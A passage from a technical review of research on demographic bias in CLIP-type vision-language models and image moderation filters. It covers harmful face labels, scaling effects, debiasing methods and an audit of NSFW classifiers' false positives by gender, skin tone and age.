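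Agarwal and colleagues tried thresholds in another experiment, on photographs of members of the US Congress. They gave CLIP 300 occupations as labels and kept every label whose share passed the threshold. At 4%, the leading labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split among 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so the lower threshold let in labels with shares barely above that. For a given photograph, shares of 0.5% and 4% differ by only about 0.02 in cosine similarity.

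Those cut-offs apply to softmax shares, so the labels still compete with each other, unlike the harm descriptions in Stable Diffusion's checker. Even so, operators who lower a threshold to catch more harmful pictures risk adding stereotyped matches, because the stereotypes appeared in CLIP's weak matches. Disparities can also change with the cut-off. With a different list of labels, CLIP applied "executive" only to men at a 4% cut-off, but to both men and women at 0.5%.

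The FairFace test shows that, with one list of labels, CLIP placed some people's faces closer to "gorilla" or "thief" than to a plain description of them, and that this happened to some groups much more than others. The test can't be used to estimate the share of harmless pictures a filter would block, because moderation filters mostly process whole scenes and their harm descriptions usually name content such as nudity, not kinds of people. Agarwal and colleagues call their experiments "not comprehensive".

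The test applies more directly to filters that must choose one label from a fixed list. Their operators need harmless labels that fit ordinary pictures of people from every group, or the filter will give some of those pictures harmful labels. But each harmless label also creates another way for harmful pictures to pass. If a filter for abuse images included the label "child", a picture of abuse might match that word best and pass. OpenAI's test could not measure this risk, because none of its portraits were harmful.

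## Later face tests on open models, and attempts to remove the bias

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so its 2021 test on faces couldn't show where the harmful labels came from. Researchers have since turned to OpenCLIP, an open family of models built the same way. Many of these models were trained on LAION's public collections of captioned web images. The family includes versions of the same encoder trained on different amounts of data, which makes it easier to study one cause at a time.

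### More training data, and more "criminals"

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models, each of which had to match every portrait to one of eight labels. The labels were OpenAI's seven harmful ones and the harmless "human being". Some models were trained on LAION-400M, which has 400 million image-caption pairs, and others on LAION-2B, which has 2 billion. The 597 portraits came from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone has a neutral expression, the same lighting and the same grey T-shirt. Differences in smiles or lighting, which could have affected OpenAI's results, therefore can't explain differences between groups here.

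This table gives the percentage of men whom each encoder labelled "criminal", first with 400 million training pairs and then with 2 billion:

| Men | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men in ViT-L/14, the largest of these encoders. These figures are percentage points. The rate for Black men rose sixfold, and the rate for Latino men rose from about one portrait in 52 to 37 in 52. The abstract also reports decreases of 20% and 47% for the smaller models, but these figures, also in percentage points, come from ViT-B/32 alone. In ViT-B/16, the rates fell by 40 and 46 points.

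For Black and Latino men, the increase in "criminal" labels in the large model mostly replaced another harmful label. The share labeled "suspicious person" fell 65 points among Black men and 75 among Latino men. The share given either label hardly changed for Black men and fell a little for Latino men, so a forced-choice filter that blocked both labels would have treated them much as before. The change was worse for White women, among whom the share labeled "human being" fell 56 points, while "criminal" rose 21 and "suspicious person" rose 34. Asian men benefited, with the share labeled "human being" rising 50 points.

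The very high rates depend on the set-up. Seven of the eight labels were harmful, and the only alternative was "human being", which is an unusual caption for a portrait. Pictures of unsmiling people in identical T-shirts may also resemble police photographs, which would raise the rate for everyone. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, or a different sentence around them, could reverse the results. They also had no control over how OpenCLIP's developers trained the models, and LAION accepted looser matches between image and caption in its larger collection. The test shows that more data did not reliably reduce harmful labels, but it can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

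### Encoder size, data size and data source

Al Sahili and colleagues compared CLIP with OpenCLIP in a larger experiment, using two measures that separate how unequal the harmful labels are from how common they are. Max Skew is the relative gap between two groups. If a model gives a harmful label to a share p₁ of one group and p₂ of the other, then:

Max Skew = max( |p₁ − p₂| / p₂ , |p₂ − p₁| / p₁ )

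This is the larger rate divided by the smaller, minus 1. In the researchers' example of 12% and 8%, it is 0.5. For race, the researchers average it over all pairs of groups. Harm Rate is the share of all portraits that get the harmful label, which is 10% in this example if the groups are the same size.

Max Skew can become very large when one group's rate is close to zero. In OpenAI's test, 24.9% of White faces and 1.3% of East Asian faces were given crime-related labels, which would give a skew of about 18. The measure also doesn't show which group fared worse.

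The team used portraits from FairFace and photographs from PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in settings such as offices and sports grounds. These are the results for crime labels:

| Model and training pairs | FairFace: gender skew | FairFace: race skew | FairFace: Harm Rate | PATA: gender skew | PATA: race skew | PATA: Harm Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, 400M | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% | 1.09 | 3.59 | 3% |
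| CLIP L/14, 400M | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% | 0.20 | 1.54 | 5% |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 400M | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% | 1.86 | 0.69 | 8% |
| OpenCLIP B/32, 2B | 1.07 | 1.30 | 5% | 1.98 | 1.34 | 7% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 400M | 2.18 | 2.76 | 3% | 3.10 | 2.18 | 8% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, 2B | 2.65 | 4.02 | 3% | 1.24 | 4.64 | 7% |

A larger encoder greatly reduced CLIP's gender skew on both FairFace and PATA. CLIP's race skew nearly tripled on FairFace and fell by more than half on PATA, although the paper's text describes it as flat. In OpenCLIP, the larger encoder had a higher race skew in all four comparisons and a higher gender skew in three. On FairFace, it also assigned fewer crime labels and spread them less evenly.

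Increasing OpenCLIP's training data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised six of the eight skews, all but race skew in the small model on FairFace and gender skew in the large model on PATA. Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure of bias got worse, but their table doesn't support this, and the Harm Rate never rose.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the "criminal" labels from the Chicago portraits. On FairFace, the large OpenCLIP model gave crime labels to 3% of faces with either amount of training data, while what is probably the same model labeled 77% of Black men in the Chicago portraits as criminals. The two tests used different photographs and different labels. Al Sahili and colleagues included 14 harmless labels, such as "a photo of a black man", and a face will usually match one of these better than it matches "human being".

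The source of the data also affected skew, but not in a consistent direction. At 400 million pairs, OpenCLIP had a higher gender skew than CLIP in three of four comparisons and a lower race skew in three of four. The abstract states the opposite, that LAION's data improved gender fairness and worsened racial skew. The individual figures in the table are a better guide than the abstract, but each describes one trained model, and a second training run might give different figures.

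Two wider surveys also found that data matters more than encoder size. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly 131 CLIP-type models linked groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant things. The training dataset predicted these links best, and the architecture hardly mattered. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models on pictures with misleading cues, such as a country car pasted onto a city street. They scored each model by its accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst. On the car task, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with this score (0.05), while the amount of training data had a moderate one (0.41).

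The two surveys support different choices of training data. Ghate and colleagues found stronger social associations in models whose training pairs a neural network had selected for performance. Sarridis and colleagues got some of their best results from datasets selected in this way. Both findings can be true, because a model may become better at recognizing hair colour or cars in unusual pictures and still link some groups with unpleasant words. The associations are more relevant to moderation, though neither survey tested harm descriptions.

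### Animal labels in video frames

OpenCLIP gave almost no animal labels in the tests on the Chicago portraits and FairFace, but *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that such labels were common with a different list. The Meta AI team cropped 26,358 faces from videos of people in seven countries. The labels were the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, mostly objects and animals, plus "people" and "face". The team counted 20 of them as harmful: 18 kinds of primate, "pig" and "cockroach".

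The researchers counted a face as harmfully labelled if at least three of its five best matches were on the harmful list. Averaged over the models, 72.9% of faces with the darkest skin on a six-step scale were harmfully labelled, compared with 21.6% of those with the lightest. For 245 of 5,566 people, every video produced a harmful result, so a single bad frame can't explain those cases. Face masks sharply reduced the rate, which suggests that the labels depended on features around the nose and mouth.

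The scoring rule explains part of these high rates. Only two labels were classed as human, so at least three of a face's five best matches had to be non-human. A face whose top two matches were "people" and "face" could still count as harmfully labelled if the next three were labels for monkeys. But the same rule applied to every face, so it doesn't explain why the rate was more than three times as high for the darkest skin.

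BLIP-2, a newer model that also learns to write captions, gave harmful labels to 44.5% of faces with the darkest skin and 6.7% of those with the lightest. The rate for the darkest skin was well below the 72.9% average, and the gap between the two rates was 38 percentage points, compared with an average of 51. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2's disparity is more than twice as bad as CLIP's, because the ratio between the two rates is about 7 to 1 for BLIP-2 and about 3 to 1 for CLIP. The ratio can mislead because it reflects how unevenly BLIP-2's errors were spread, but not that a person with dark skin would have been less likely to get a harmful label from it.

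Which gender received harmful labels more often varied by model. CLIP ViT-B/32 gave them to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men. In OpenAI's earlier test, men received more of the crime labels. An operator can't assume that the group worst affected by one model or label list will be worst affected by another.

### Faces closest to "terrorist"

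Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compared faces with one description at a time, as a filter with thresholds does. They compiled 374 words that could do harm if a model linked them to one group, and put each into a description such as "a photo of a terrorist". For each description, they retrieved the 100 most similar faces from FairFace, which are the faces a filter would block if its threshold were just low enough to catch 100.

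For "terrorist", most of those faces belonged to Middle Eastern men. The researchers also calculated how far a group's average similarity to a description, t, lies from that of everybody else:

association = (average cos(v, t) for the group − average cos(v, t) for all others) / standard deviation over all faces

In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, "terrorist" had an association of 1.05 with Middle Eastern faces. The strongest associations with crime words were much weaker for Black faces ("felon", 0.37) and White faces ("psychopath", 0.32).

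The effect of such scores on a filter can be roughly estimated by assuming that similarities follow a bell curve of the same width in every group. If an operator sets a threshold that 5% of other people's faces exceed, about 28% of Middle Eastern faces would exceed it with an association of 1.05, and about 10% with an association of 0.37. Real curves may have other shapes, and a sensible operator would set the threshold much higher, but the disparity usually grows as the threshold rises. Stable Diffusion's checker has no such harm description, but a filter for extremist content might well use the word.

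### Tracing the associations to training captions

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* offers the most direct evidence of where such associations come from. The team used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in the collection. They then compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime words with the people in the whole collection.

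| Group | Change in the group's share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The threefold share for Middle Eastern people fits the result for "terrorist". The fall for White people supports the view that many White faces in OpenAI's test got crime labels because the other labels in the list fit them poorly, rather than because the model had learned to link them with crime.

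The researchers used gender to test how far captions predict a model's behaviour. For thousands of words for social roles, they measured how often each word appeared with pictures of women only rather than men only. They compared this with how much closer OpenCLIP placed the word to women's pictures than to men's. A linear fit accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in the model, depending on the test pictures. Hamidieh and colleagues had found the same kind of imbalance by counting pronouns in LAION-400M captions. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 69% of those with "nurse" referred to women and 74% of those with "ceo" referred to men.

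*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tried to link captions with model behaviour, but the results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White. The captions contain a racial skew in crime words, and OpenCLIP shows racial skews in crime labels, but nobody has measured how much of the skew in the labels comes from the captions. A firm answer would probably require training models on rebalanced data.

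More data from the same web does not correct an imbalance of this kind. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) analysed about 80,000 faces from LAION's English collection of 2 billion pairs and its multilingual counterpart. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces in both, and men were the majority. Angry expressions were more common among men than chance would predict, and happy ones among women. If a larger collection has much the same mix as a smaller one, training on it repeats the same patterns more often.

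### Three ways to remove the bias

Retraining on better data is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct models after training. Al Sahili and colleagues tested three corrections that change how the model represents text and leave the image encoder unchanged.

- Bias Prompts takes the embeddings of phrases such as "male" and "female", and removes from every label the part that points in their direction. A further step adjusts the calculation so that pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" end up close together. It needs no training pictures.
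- Prompt Array puts a few learned tokens, which stand in for words, in front of each sensitive label. During training, a second network tries to guess a person's gender or race from the similarity scores, and the tokens change until it fails. This requires pictures labelled with those attributes.
- SANER adds a small network after the text encoder. It learns to place a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a person" at equal distances from the male and female versions. It leaves phrases that name a gender as they are.

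The researchers ran only Bias Prompts on OpenAI's CLIP. They give closed weights as the reason, although OpenAI has published the weights. This table shows crime labels on FairFace before and after each correction, for models trained on 400 million pairs:

| Model and method | Gender skew | Race skew | Harm Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32, Bias Prompts | 1.19 → 0.11 | 1.81 → 2.95 | 8% → 28% |
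| CLIP L/14, Bias Prompts | 0.23 → 1.09 | 5.28 → 0.98 | 13% → 30% |
| OpenCLIP B/32, Bias Prompts | 0.45 → 0.47 | 1.64 → 1.75 | 6% → 14% |
| OpenCLIP B/32, Prompt Array | 0.45 → 0.71 | 1.64 → 1.51 | 6% → 6% |
| OpenCLIP B/32, SANER | 0.45 → 0.21 | 1.64 → 1.49 | 6% → 10% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, Bias Prompts | 2.18 → 0.12 | 2.76 → 4.31 | 3% → 9% |
| OpenCLIP L/14, Prompt Array | 2.18 → 2.23 | 2.76 → 2.14 | 3% → 3% |
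| OpenCLIP L/14, SANER | 2.18 → 2.84 | 2.76 → 1.85 | 3% → 4% |

Bias Prompts reduced gender skew the most, but it raised the Harm Rate in every row. Prompt Array and SANER modestly reduced race skew in these rows and changed the Harm Rate much less. SANER worked less well on PATA, where race skew rose in three of four OpenCLIP models.

Correcting one kind of bias can make another worse. Hamidieh and colleagues tested DebiasCLIP, which uses the Prompt Array approach to reduce gender bias. Of their four models, it had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. It linked "terrorist" to Middle Eastern men even more strongly than OpenAI's CLIP did. The version of CLIP in that comparison also has a different encoder, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

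### More equal and more often wrong

Judged by gender skew alone, the result for CLIP ViT-B/32 would look like a success. The before and after figures can be compared, because the paper's appendix gives one list of labels for all experiments: 14 for people, three for crime and four for animals. Some other cells in the table of corrected models repeat exactly from one model to another, which may be a copying error, but the crime figures for ViT-B/32 don't.

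FairFace has equal numbers of men and women, so the skew and the Harm Rate together imply a rate for each sex. Before the correction, about 5% of one sex and 11% of the other got a crime label. Afterwards, the figures were about 27% and 30%. The gap narrowed because both rates rose and the lower one rose more.

The harmless labels may have caused much of the increase. Bias Prompts changes every label on the list, including "a photo of a black man" and the 13 others that describe people by race and sex. Once the method removes race and sex from those labels, they have little left to match them to a particular face, so "a photo of a criminal" is the best match more often. The researchers did not test this explanation. It can't be the full explanation, because the share of negative matches also rose from 15% to 63% on a separate list of words about power and status, which names no race or sex.

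A filter with a threshold has no harmless labels to weaken, but the same correction can still make it block more people. Suppose g is an arrow of length 1 that represents gender. Leaving out the adjustment for pairs, Bias Prompts replaces a harm description t with:

t′ = t − (t · g) g

Suppose t has length 1 and t · g is 0.3. A harmless picture of a man has a similarity of 0.25 to the description, a comparable picture of a woman has 0.23, and g accounts for the whole difference. At a threshold of 0.24, the filter blocks only the man's picture. Removing g brings both dot products to 0.24, but it also shortens the description's arrow from 1 to about 0.954. Cosine similarity divides by that length, so both pictures now have a similarity of about 0.252 and the filter blocks both.

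If the operator raised the threshold to 0.26, both pictures would pass, but so might some harmful pictures that the filter used to catch. After correcting the embeddings, the operator therefore needs to set a new threshold and measure both kinds of error again for each group.

Papers on newer corrections don't always report the figures an operator would need. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) compares its method with Bias Prompts on fairness tests with faces and on general recognition tasks. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) measures utility by accuracy in recognizing occupations, and fairness by the difference between two groups' rates for each label, averaged over the labels. By that fairness measure, a change in rates from 5% and 11% to 27% and 30% would count as an improvement, because the difference falls from 6 points to 3.

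## An audit of three filters for sexual images

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured how often three filters flagged harmless pictures of women and men. Developers had used these filters to clean datasets or check generated pictures. The researchers ran each filter on more than 22,000 photographs of people, all presumed harmless, and counted the ones it flagged. A test that makes CLIP choose among labels for a face can't measure how often a working filter makes this mistake.

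Two of the researchers had already seen signs of a gender gap. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the captions of 4,614 web photographs, and its safety checker flagged 36 of the resulting pictures. Photographs of women made up 35% of the originals but 52% of those whose captions led to a flagged picture. Because so few pictures were flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the 52% figure is wide, from about 35% to 68%. The generator could also have caused the gap by adding nudity more often when the prompt described a woman. The 2024 audit ruled out that possibility by using real photographs.

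### The filters and the photographs

The three filters work in different ways:

- The conventional network, an InceptionV3, learned from example images and uses neither CLIP nor text. It scores each image for five categories: porn, sexual, hentai (sexual drawings in the style of Japanese comics), neutral and drawings. The researchers counted an image as flagged if its porn score was above 0.7.
- The embedding classifier comes from LAION, which released it alongside its LAION-5B dataset. A small three-layer network takes the CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding of an image and returns a score from 0 to 1. Again, the cut-off was 0.7.
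- The similarity filter is Stable Diffusion's safety checker, with its 17 harm descriptions.

The embedding classifier and the similarity filter use the same CLIP image encoder, which LAION left unchanged when it trained the classifier. Differences between their decisions therefore come almost entirely from how they use the image embeddings.

The photographs of people came from two collections, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO. GCC consists of captioned pictures that a program gathered from the web. MSCOCO consists of photographs with labelled objects and is widely used in computer vision. Annotators had recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of people in parts of both collections, and their apparent age in GCC. Three annotators looked at each person in GCC, and all three agreed on gender about 92% of the time. Leu and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had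 the same label. This left 4,037 photographs of women and 7,069 of men in GCC, and 3,611 of women and 8,017 of men in MSCOCO. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures without people.

The researchers treated every photograph as harmless, so every flag counts as a false positive. This assumption is reasonable because GCC's developers had filtered out pornography, but the researchers mention that some flagged images had "a more sexually explicit tone". A strict policy might forbid a few of them.

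### The gender gap and the trained layer

This table gives the false positive rates in percent:

| Filter | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Embedding classifier | 18.53 | 0.66 | 5.12 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Similarity filter | 5.55 | 4.11 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.12 |

The paper gives the conventional network's flag rate on pictures without people as 0.397%, but the network flagged 10 of 11,685, which is 0.09%. The paper also reports 834 flags in total for the embedding classifier on GCC, slightly more than the figure of about 795 implied by its rates by gender. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison between women and men.

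On GCC, the embedding classifier flagged almost one in five photographs of women, 28 times its rate for men. Women's photographs made up 36% of the set and about 94% of those it flagged. The similarity filter's rate for women was only 1.35 times its rate for men, but the difference of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 2.3) is too large to attribute to chance. On MSCOCO, this difference almost disappeared. The similarity filter flagged photographs of people there hardly more often than pictures without people, so many of its errors may have had little to do with the people shown.

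The ratio between two groups' rates depends partly on the cut-off, but the contrast between the filters is much too large for their different cut-offs to explain. Suppose that each filter's scores, on some suitable scale, follow bell curves of the same width for women and men. Given the filters' rates on GCC, the average for women would then be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average for men with the embedding classifier, and about 0.14 above with the similarity filter. On MSCOCO, the distances would be 0.8 and almost zero.

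Most of the gender gap therefore came from the trained layer. CLIP's image encoder also contributes, because the embedding must carry information about gender, or about something closely tied to it, for the classifier to separate the two groups so sharply. But similarity to the 17 harm descriptions barely depends on that information, while the trained network weights it heavily. The conventional network, which doesn't use CLIP, also flagged women about six times as often as men on GCC. The two filters that learned from example pictures had the largest relative gaps. Two trained filters are too few to establish a rule, and an embedding classifier trained on different pictures might have a smaller gap.

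On GCC, the CLIP embedding classifier was much more accurate than the CLIP similarity filter on harmless photographs of men, but much less accurate on those of women. An operator who tested both filters mainly on pictures of men would therefore choose the embedding classifier, despite its worse performance on pictures of women.

The errors also change the mix of pictures that remain after filtering. Among the GCC photographs in the audit, those of men outnumbered those of women by 1.75 to 1. Deleting everything the embedding classifier flagged would raise this ratio to about 2.1 to 1, while deleting everything the similarity filter flagged would raise it only to about 1.8 to 1.

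### The pictures behind the embedding classifier

LAION's account of its training data suggests a reason for the gap. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), the team collected examples by searching an earlier dataset for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to keywords for the categories "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" and "sexy". This produced about 682,000 images, although Leu and colleagues give about 242,000 for the classifier. The team counted the last three categories as NSFW. The training script in *nsfw clip*, a copy of the classifier's code on Hugging Face, also gives those three one label and the other two a different one.

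A picture can be "sexy" without showing any nudity. By LAION's counts, such pictures made up about 14% of the NSFW examples. If they mostly showed women, which seems likely given how people use the word online, the network would have learned to treat a woman posing in ordinary clothes as a sign of NSFW content. Pornographic examples could have had a similar effect if they showed women's faces more often than the neutral examples did.

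The "sexy" training examples may also help explain why the embedding classifier flagged women so much more often than the conventional network did. The conventional network has a separate category for sexual images that aren't pornographic, and the researchers ignored its score for that category, so a suggestive photograph could score high there and still pass. The embedding classifier has only one score, so it can't separate suggestive images from pornographic ones. Retraining it without the "sexy" examples would show how much of the gap they cause.

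LAION's method also combines the two designs. The classifier learned from labelled examples, but CLIP's measure of each image's similarity to a keyword helped determine which images became examples of "sexy" or "porn". Any association in CLIP between women and those words could have entered the classifier this way. The safety checker's 17 descriptions don't include "sexy", so any bias from that word may affect the classifier but not the checker.

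The classifier's published accuracy did not show the gap. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites LAION's figure of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labelled images. On the GCC photographs, the classifier was right about 92.5% of the time overall, but it was right for 99.3% of the photographs of men and only 81.5% of those of women.

The classifier is still in use. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* describes a version for cleaning image datasets, with a default cut-off of 0.5. At that cut-off, the classifier would flag every photograph it flagged in the audit, and probably more.

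### Skin tone

All three filters flagged people with lighter skin more often, as these false positive rates in percent show:

| Filter | GCC, lighter | GCC, darker | MSCOCO, lighter | MSCOCO, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Embedding classifier | 8.35 | 1.91 | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| Similarity filter | 5.19 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 0.74 |

Leu and colleagues urge caution because the collections had about eight times as many photographs of people with lighter skin, which makes the rates for darker skin less precise. On GCC, for example, the similarity filter flagged about 17 of the 1,048 photographs of people with darker skin. But a small group doesn't by itself produce a low rate, and for both CLIP filters the gaps in both collections are larger than chance would readily explain. The conventional network flagged only one photograph of people with darker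 skin on GCC and three on MSCOCO, too few to draw much of a conclusion.

For the similarity filter, skin tone was a stronger indicator of a false positive than gender. On GCC, the filter flagged people with lighter skin 3.2 times as often as people with darker skin, and women 1.35 times as often as men. On MSCOCO, its flagging rates differed twofold by skin tone and hardly at all by gender. The researchers suggest that skin tone may be the weaker indicator, which fits the embedding classifier but not the similarity filter.

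Different proportions of women in the two groups can't explain the similarity filter's result. Its rate for people with darker skin on GCC was 1.6%, well below its average for either sex. If only the proportion of women mattered, even an all-male group would have had a rate of 4.1%.

One possible reason for the lower false positive rate is that CLIP gives Black faces slightly lower similarities to some descriptions, as Hausladen and colleagues found. If the same holds for descriptions of nudity, the similarity filter would also tend to miss explicit pictures of Black people more often, which the audit could not detect. Another possible reason is that the photographs differed in how much skin they showed.

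### Age and the special care rule

Only GCC had age labels. The false positive rates, in percent, were:

| Filter | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Embedding classifier | 1.21 | 12.31 | 3.52 | 0.00 |
| Similarity filter | 9.13 | 6.79 | 3.99 | 5.83 |

Leu and colleagues write in the paper's text that the embedding classifier flagged children most and the similarity filter flagged young adults most, but this table shows the reverse. The table is probably right, though the overall rates are only a weak check. Weighting the table's rates by the number of photographs in each age group gives 6.6% for the embedding classifier and 5.7% for the similarity filter, compared with 7.5% and 4.7% across the whole GCC set. Swapping the two rows would make the match worse.

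If so, the similarity filter flagged about 68 of 745 harmless photographs of children. Its special care rule, which makes it stricter with pictures that resemble children, may be part of the reason. The researchers didn't run the filter with the rule switched off, a simple test that would show how many of the 68 photographs the rule accounts for.

Another possible explanation is the content of the photographs. Many of the flagged children were babies in diapers or without clothes, and one of the similarity filter's harm descriptions is "naked child". A policy might well allow a family photograph of a baby in a bath, but the filter has no description of such a scene to weigh against the harmful one.

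The embedding classifier has no rule for children and flagged only about nine of them. Its errors were concentrated among people aged 15 to 29. This would make sense if it had learned from "sexy" pictures, which probably show young adults more often than children or old people. The similarity filter flagged 13 of the 223 photographs of people in the oldest group, so its true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

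### Faces, sausages and doughnuts

The researchers made heat maps to find out which parts of a photograph led to a flag. For the two CLIP filters, they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and runs the filter on each version. An area gets a high value on the map if hiding it tends to lower the score. For the conventional network, they used Grad-CAM, which estimates each area's contribution from signals inside the network.

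The embedding classifier's maps centred on faces in almost every picture, even the more explicit ones. In one photograph, a woman stood beside a man who was showing much more skin, but the map highlighted the woman's face. Bare skin seemed to matter less than faces. This fits the rates by gender, and it means a fully dressed woman could still trigger the classifier.

The conventional network's maps often highlighted hands, women's faces and people eating. In pictures of eating, it responded to the mouth and the surrounding face. The researchers couldn't tell whether it associated open mouths with sex or was responding to close-ups that showed a lot of skin.

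The similarity filter also flagged pictures of people eating, but its maps mostly highlighted the food. It flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, with the doughnut's hole as the critical area. Neither of the other filters flagged pictures that showed only food. Leu and colleagues suspected that some of the 17 harm descriptions named things of a similar shape, though they said the list had not been revealed. Rando and colleagues had already recovered the list, and it includes several words for genitals and breasts. The same confusion could explain some of the 131 pictures without people that the filter flagged, but the audit doesn't break those down by subject.

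The filters flagged few men, but the researchers noticed that a significant portion of those flagged had feminine or gender-nonconforming features. They conclude that the filters respond to traits traditionally associated with women, which is consistent with the heat maps of women's faces. If they are right, the filters flag some men more often than the rates for "men" suggest, and perhaps also transgender and nonbinary people, whom the binary labels don't identify. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged men had such features, or how common the features were among men whose photographs passed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

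The heat maps show where a change in the image affects the score, but not what the filter has recognized there. The published examples come from photographs that the filters flagged. Maps of photographs that passed would help to show whether women's faces affect the score only when the filters make errors.

### Harmful pictures that the filters miss

Leu and colleagues did not measure how many sexual images each filter lets through, because they lacked a reliable set of labelled images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping such material. A filter that flags fewer harmless photographs may just be more lenient, so their results don't show which filter is best overall. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), which does include harmful images, the similarity filter scored 0.833 on sexual content, slightly better than LAION's classifier, which had the larger gender gap in the audit and scored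 0.783. A score of 1 would mean that a filter flagged every harmful image and no others.

### Differences in pose, clothing and background

The women and men in the audit were photographed in different situations. Garcia and colleagues report that annotators described 42.8% of the women in GCC as posing, compared with 21% of the men, while 5.1% of the women were doing sports, compared with 26.9% of the men. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that the average woman in MSCOCO filled 18% of the image and the average man 13%. Their analysis linked women with larger figures standing still, and men with smaller figures in action.

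Suppose a filter flagged only people who were posing, and did so at the same rate for both sexes. On GCC, it would flag women roughly twice as often as men, because about twice as many women were posing. That is more than enough to explain the similarity filter's ratio of 1.35, but far too little to explain the embedding classifier's ratio of 28. Clothing might add to the difference, for instance if posing women wore swimsuits more often than posing men, but it would have to add a great deal to account for the classifier's ratio.

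Garcia and Nakashima later examined this problem with Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025). The team trained simple models to guess a person's gender without seeing the person. On balanced samples, where random guesses would be right half the time, models given only a list of the objects in the picture were right for 81% of the GCC photographs and 76% of the MSCOCO ones. Models given only the background were right for 66% and 61%. These clues were stronger in GCC, where the audit also found the larger gender gaps.

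The team then blurred backgrounds or blacked out objects to see how CLIP's apparent gender bias changed. They ranked the photographs by similarity to prompts such as "A photo of an unkind person" and measured how far the top 1,000 were from an even split between women and men. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a light blur changed this measure by 24% on GCC and 15% on MSCOCO. Hiding a tenth of the objects changed it by 18% and 15%, respectively. Hirota and colleagues did not run the three filters, and the changes could go in either direction. But if the filters are about this sensitive, the surroundings could explain much of the similarity filter's small gap but not most of the embedding classifier's.

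Nude art partly avoids the clothing problem because none of the subjects is fully dressed. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tests three classifiers on artistic nudes from the online collection WikiArt. Two of the three wrongly flagged female figures as unsafe significantly more often than male ones. Artists may have posed women and men differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate gender, but differences in how much people normally wear can't fully explain the result. Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) presents a Guardian investigation which found that AI tools also rated women in photographs as more sexually suggestive than men, especially in pictures of exercise or pregnancy.

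A cleaner test of the three filters would use pairs of pictures that match in pose, clothing and background and differ only in the person's apparent gender. Running other models on the same photographs can also show whether the photographs produce a gap in the same direction regardless of the model. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) ran newer models, which follow written instructions and explain their decisions, on the annotated GCC pictures. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed pictures of women more often. If women's poses and clothes alone had caused the gap, all of the models should have shown a gap in the same direction.

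## Filtering of web training data by similarity

LAION built the audit's embedding classifier to flag sexual images in its web collections. A different filter, which compares each image with its caption and doesn't check for harm, determines most of what goes into those collections. Both filters matter for moderation because developers train new CLIP-type models on the remaining data, and an operator can build a similarity filter on any of those models.

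### A test of captions and a test for sexual content

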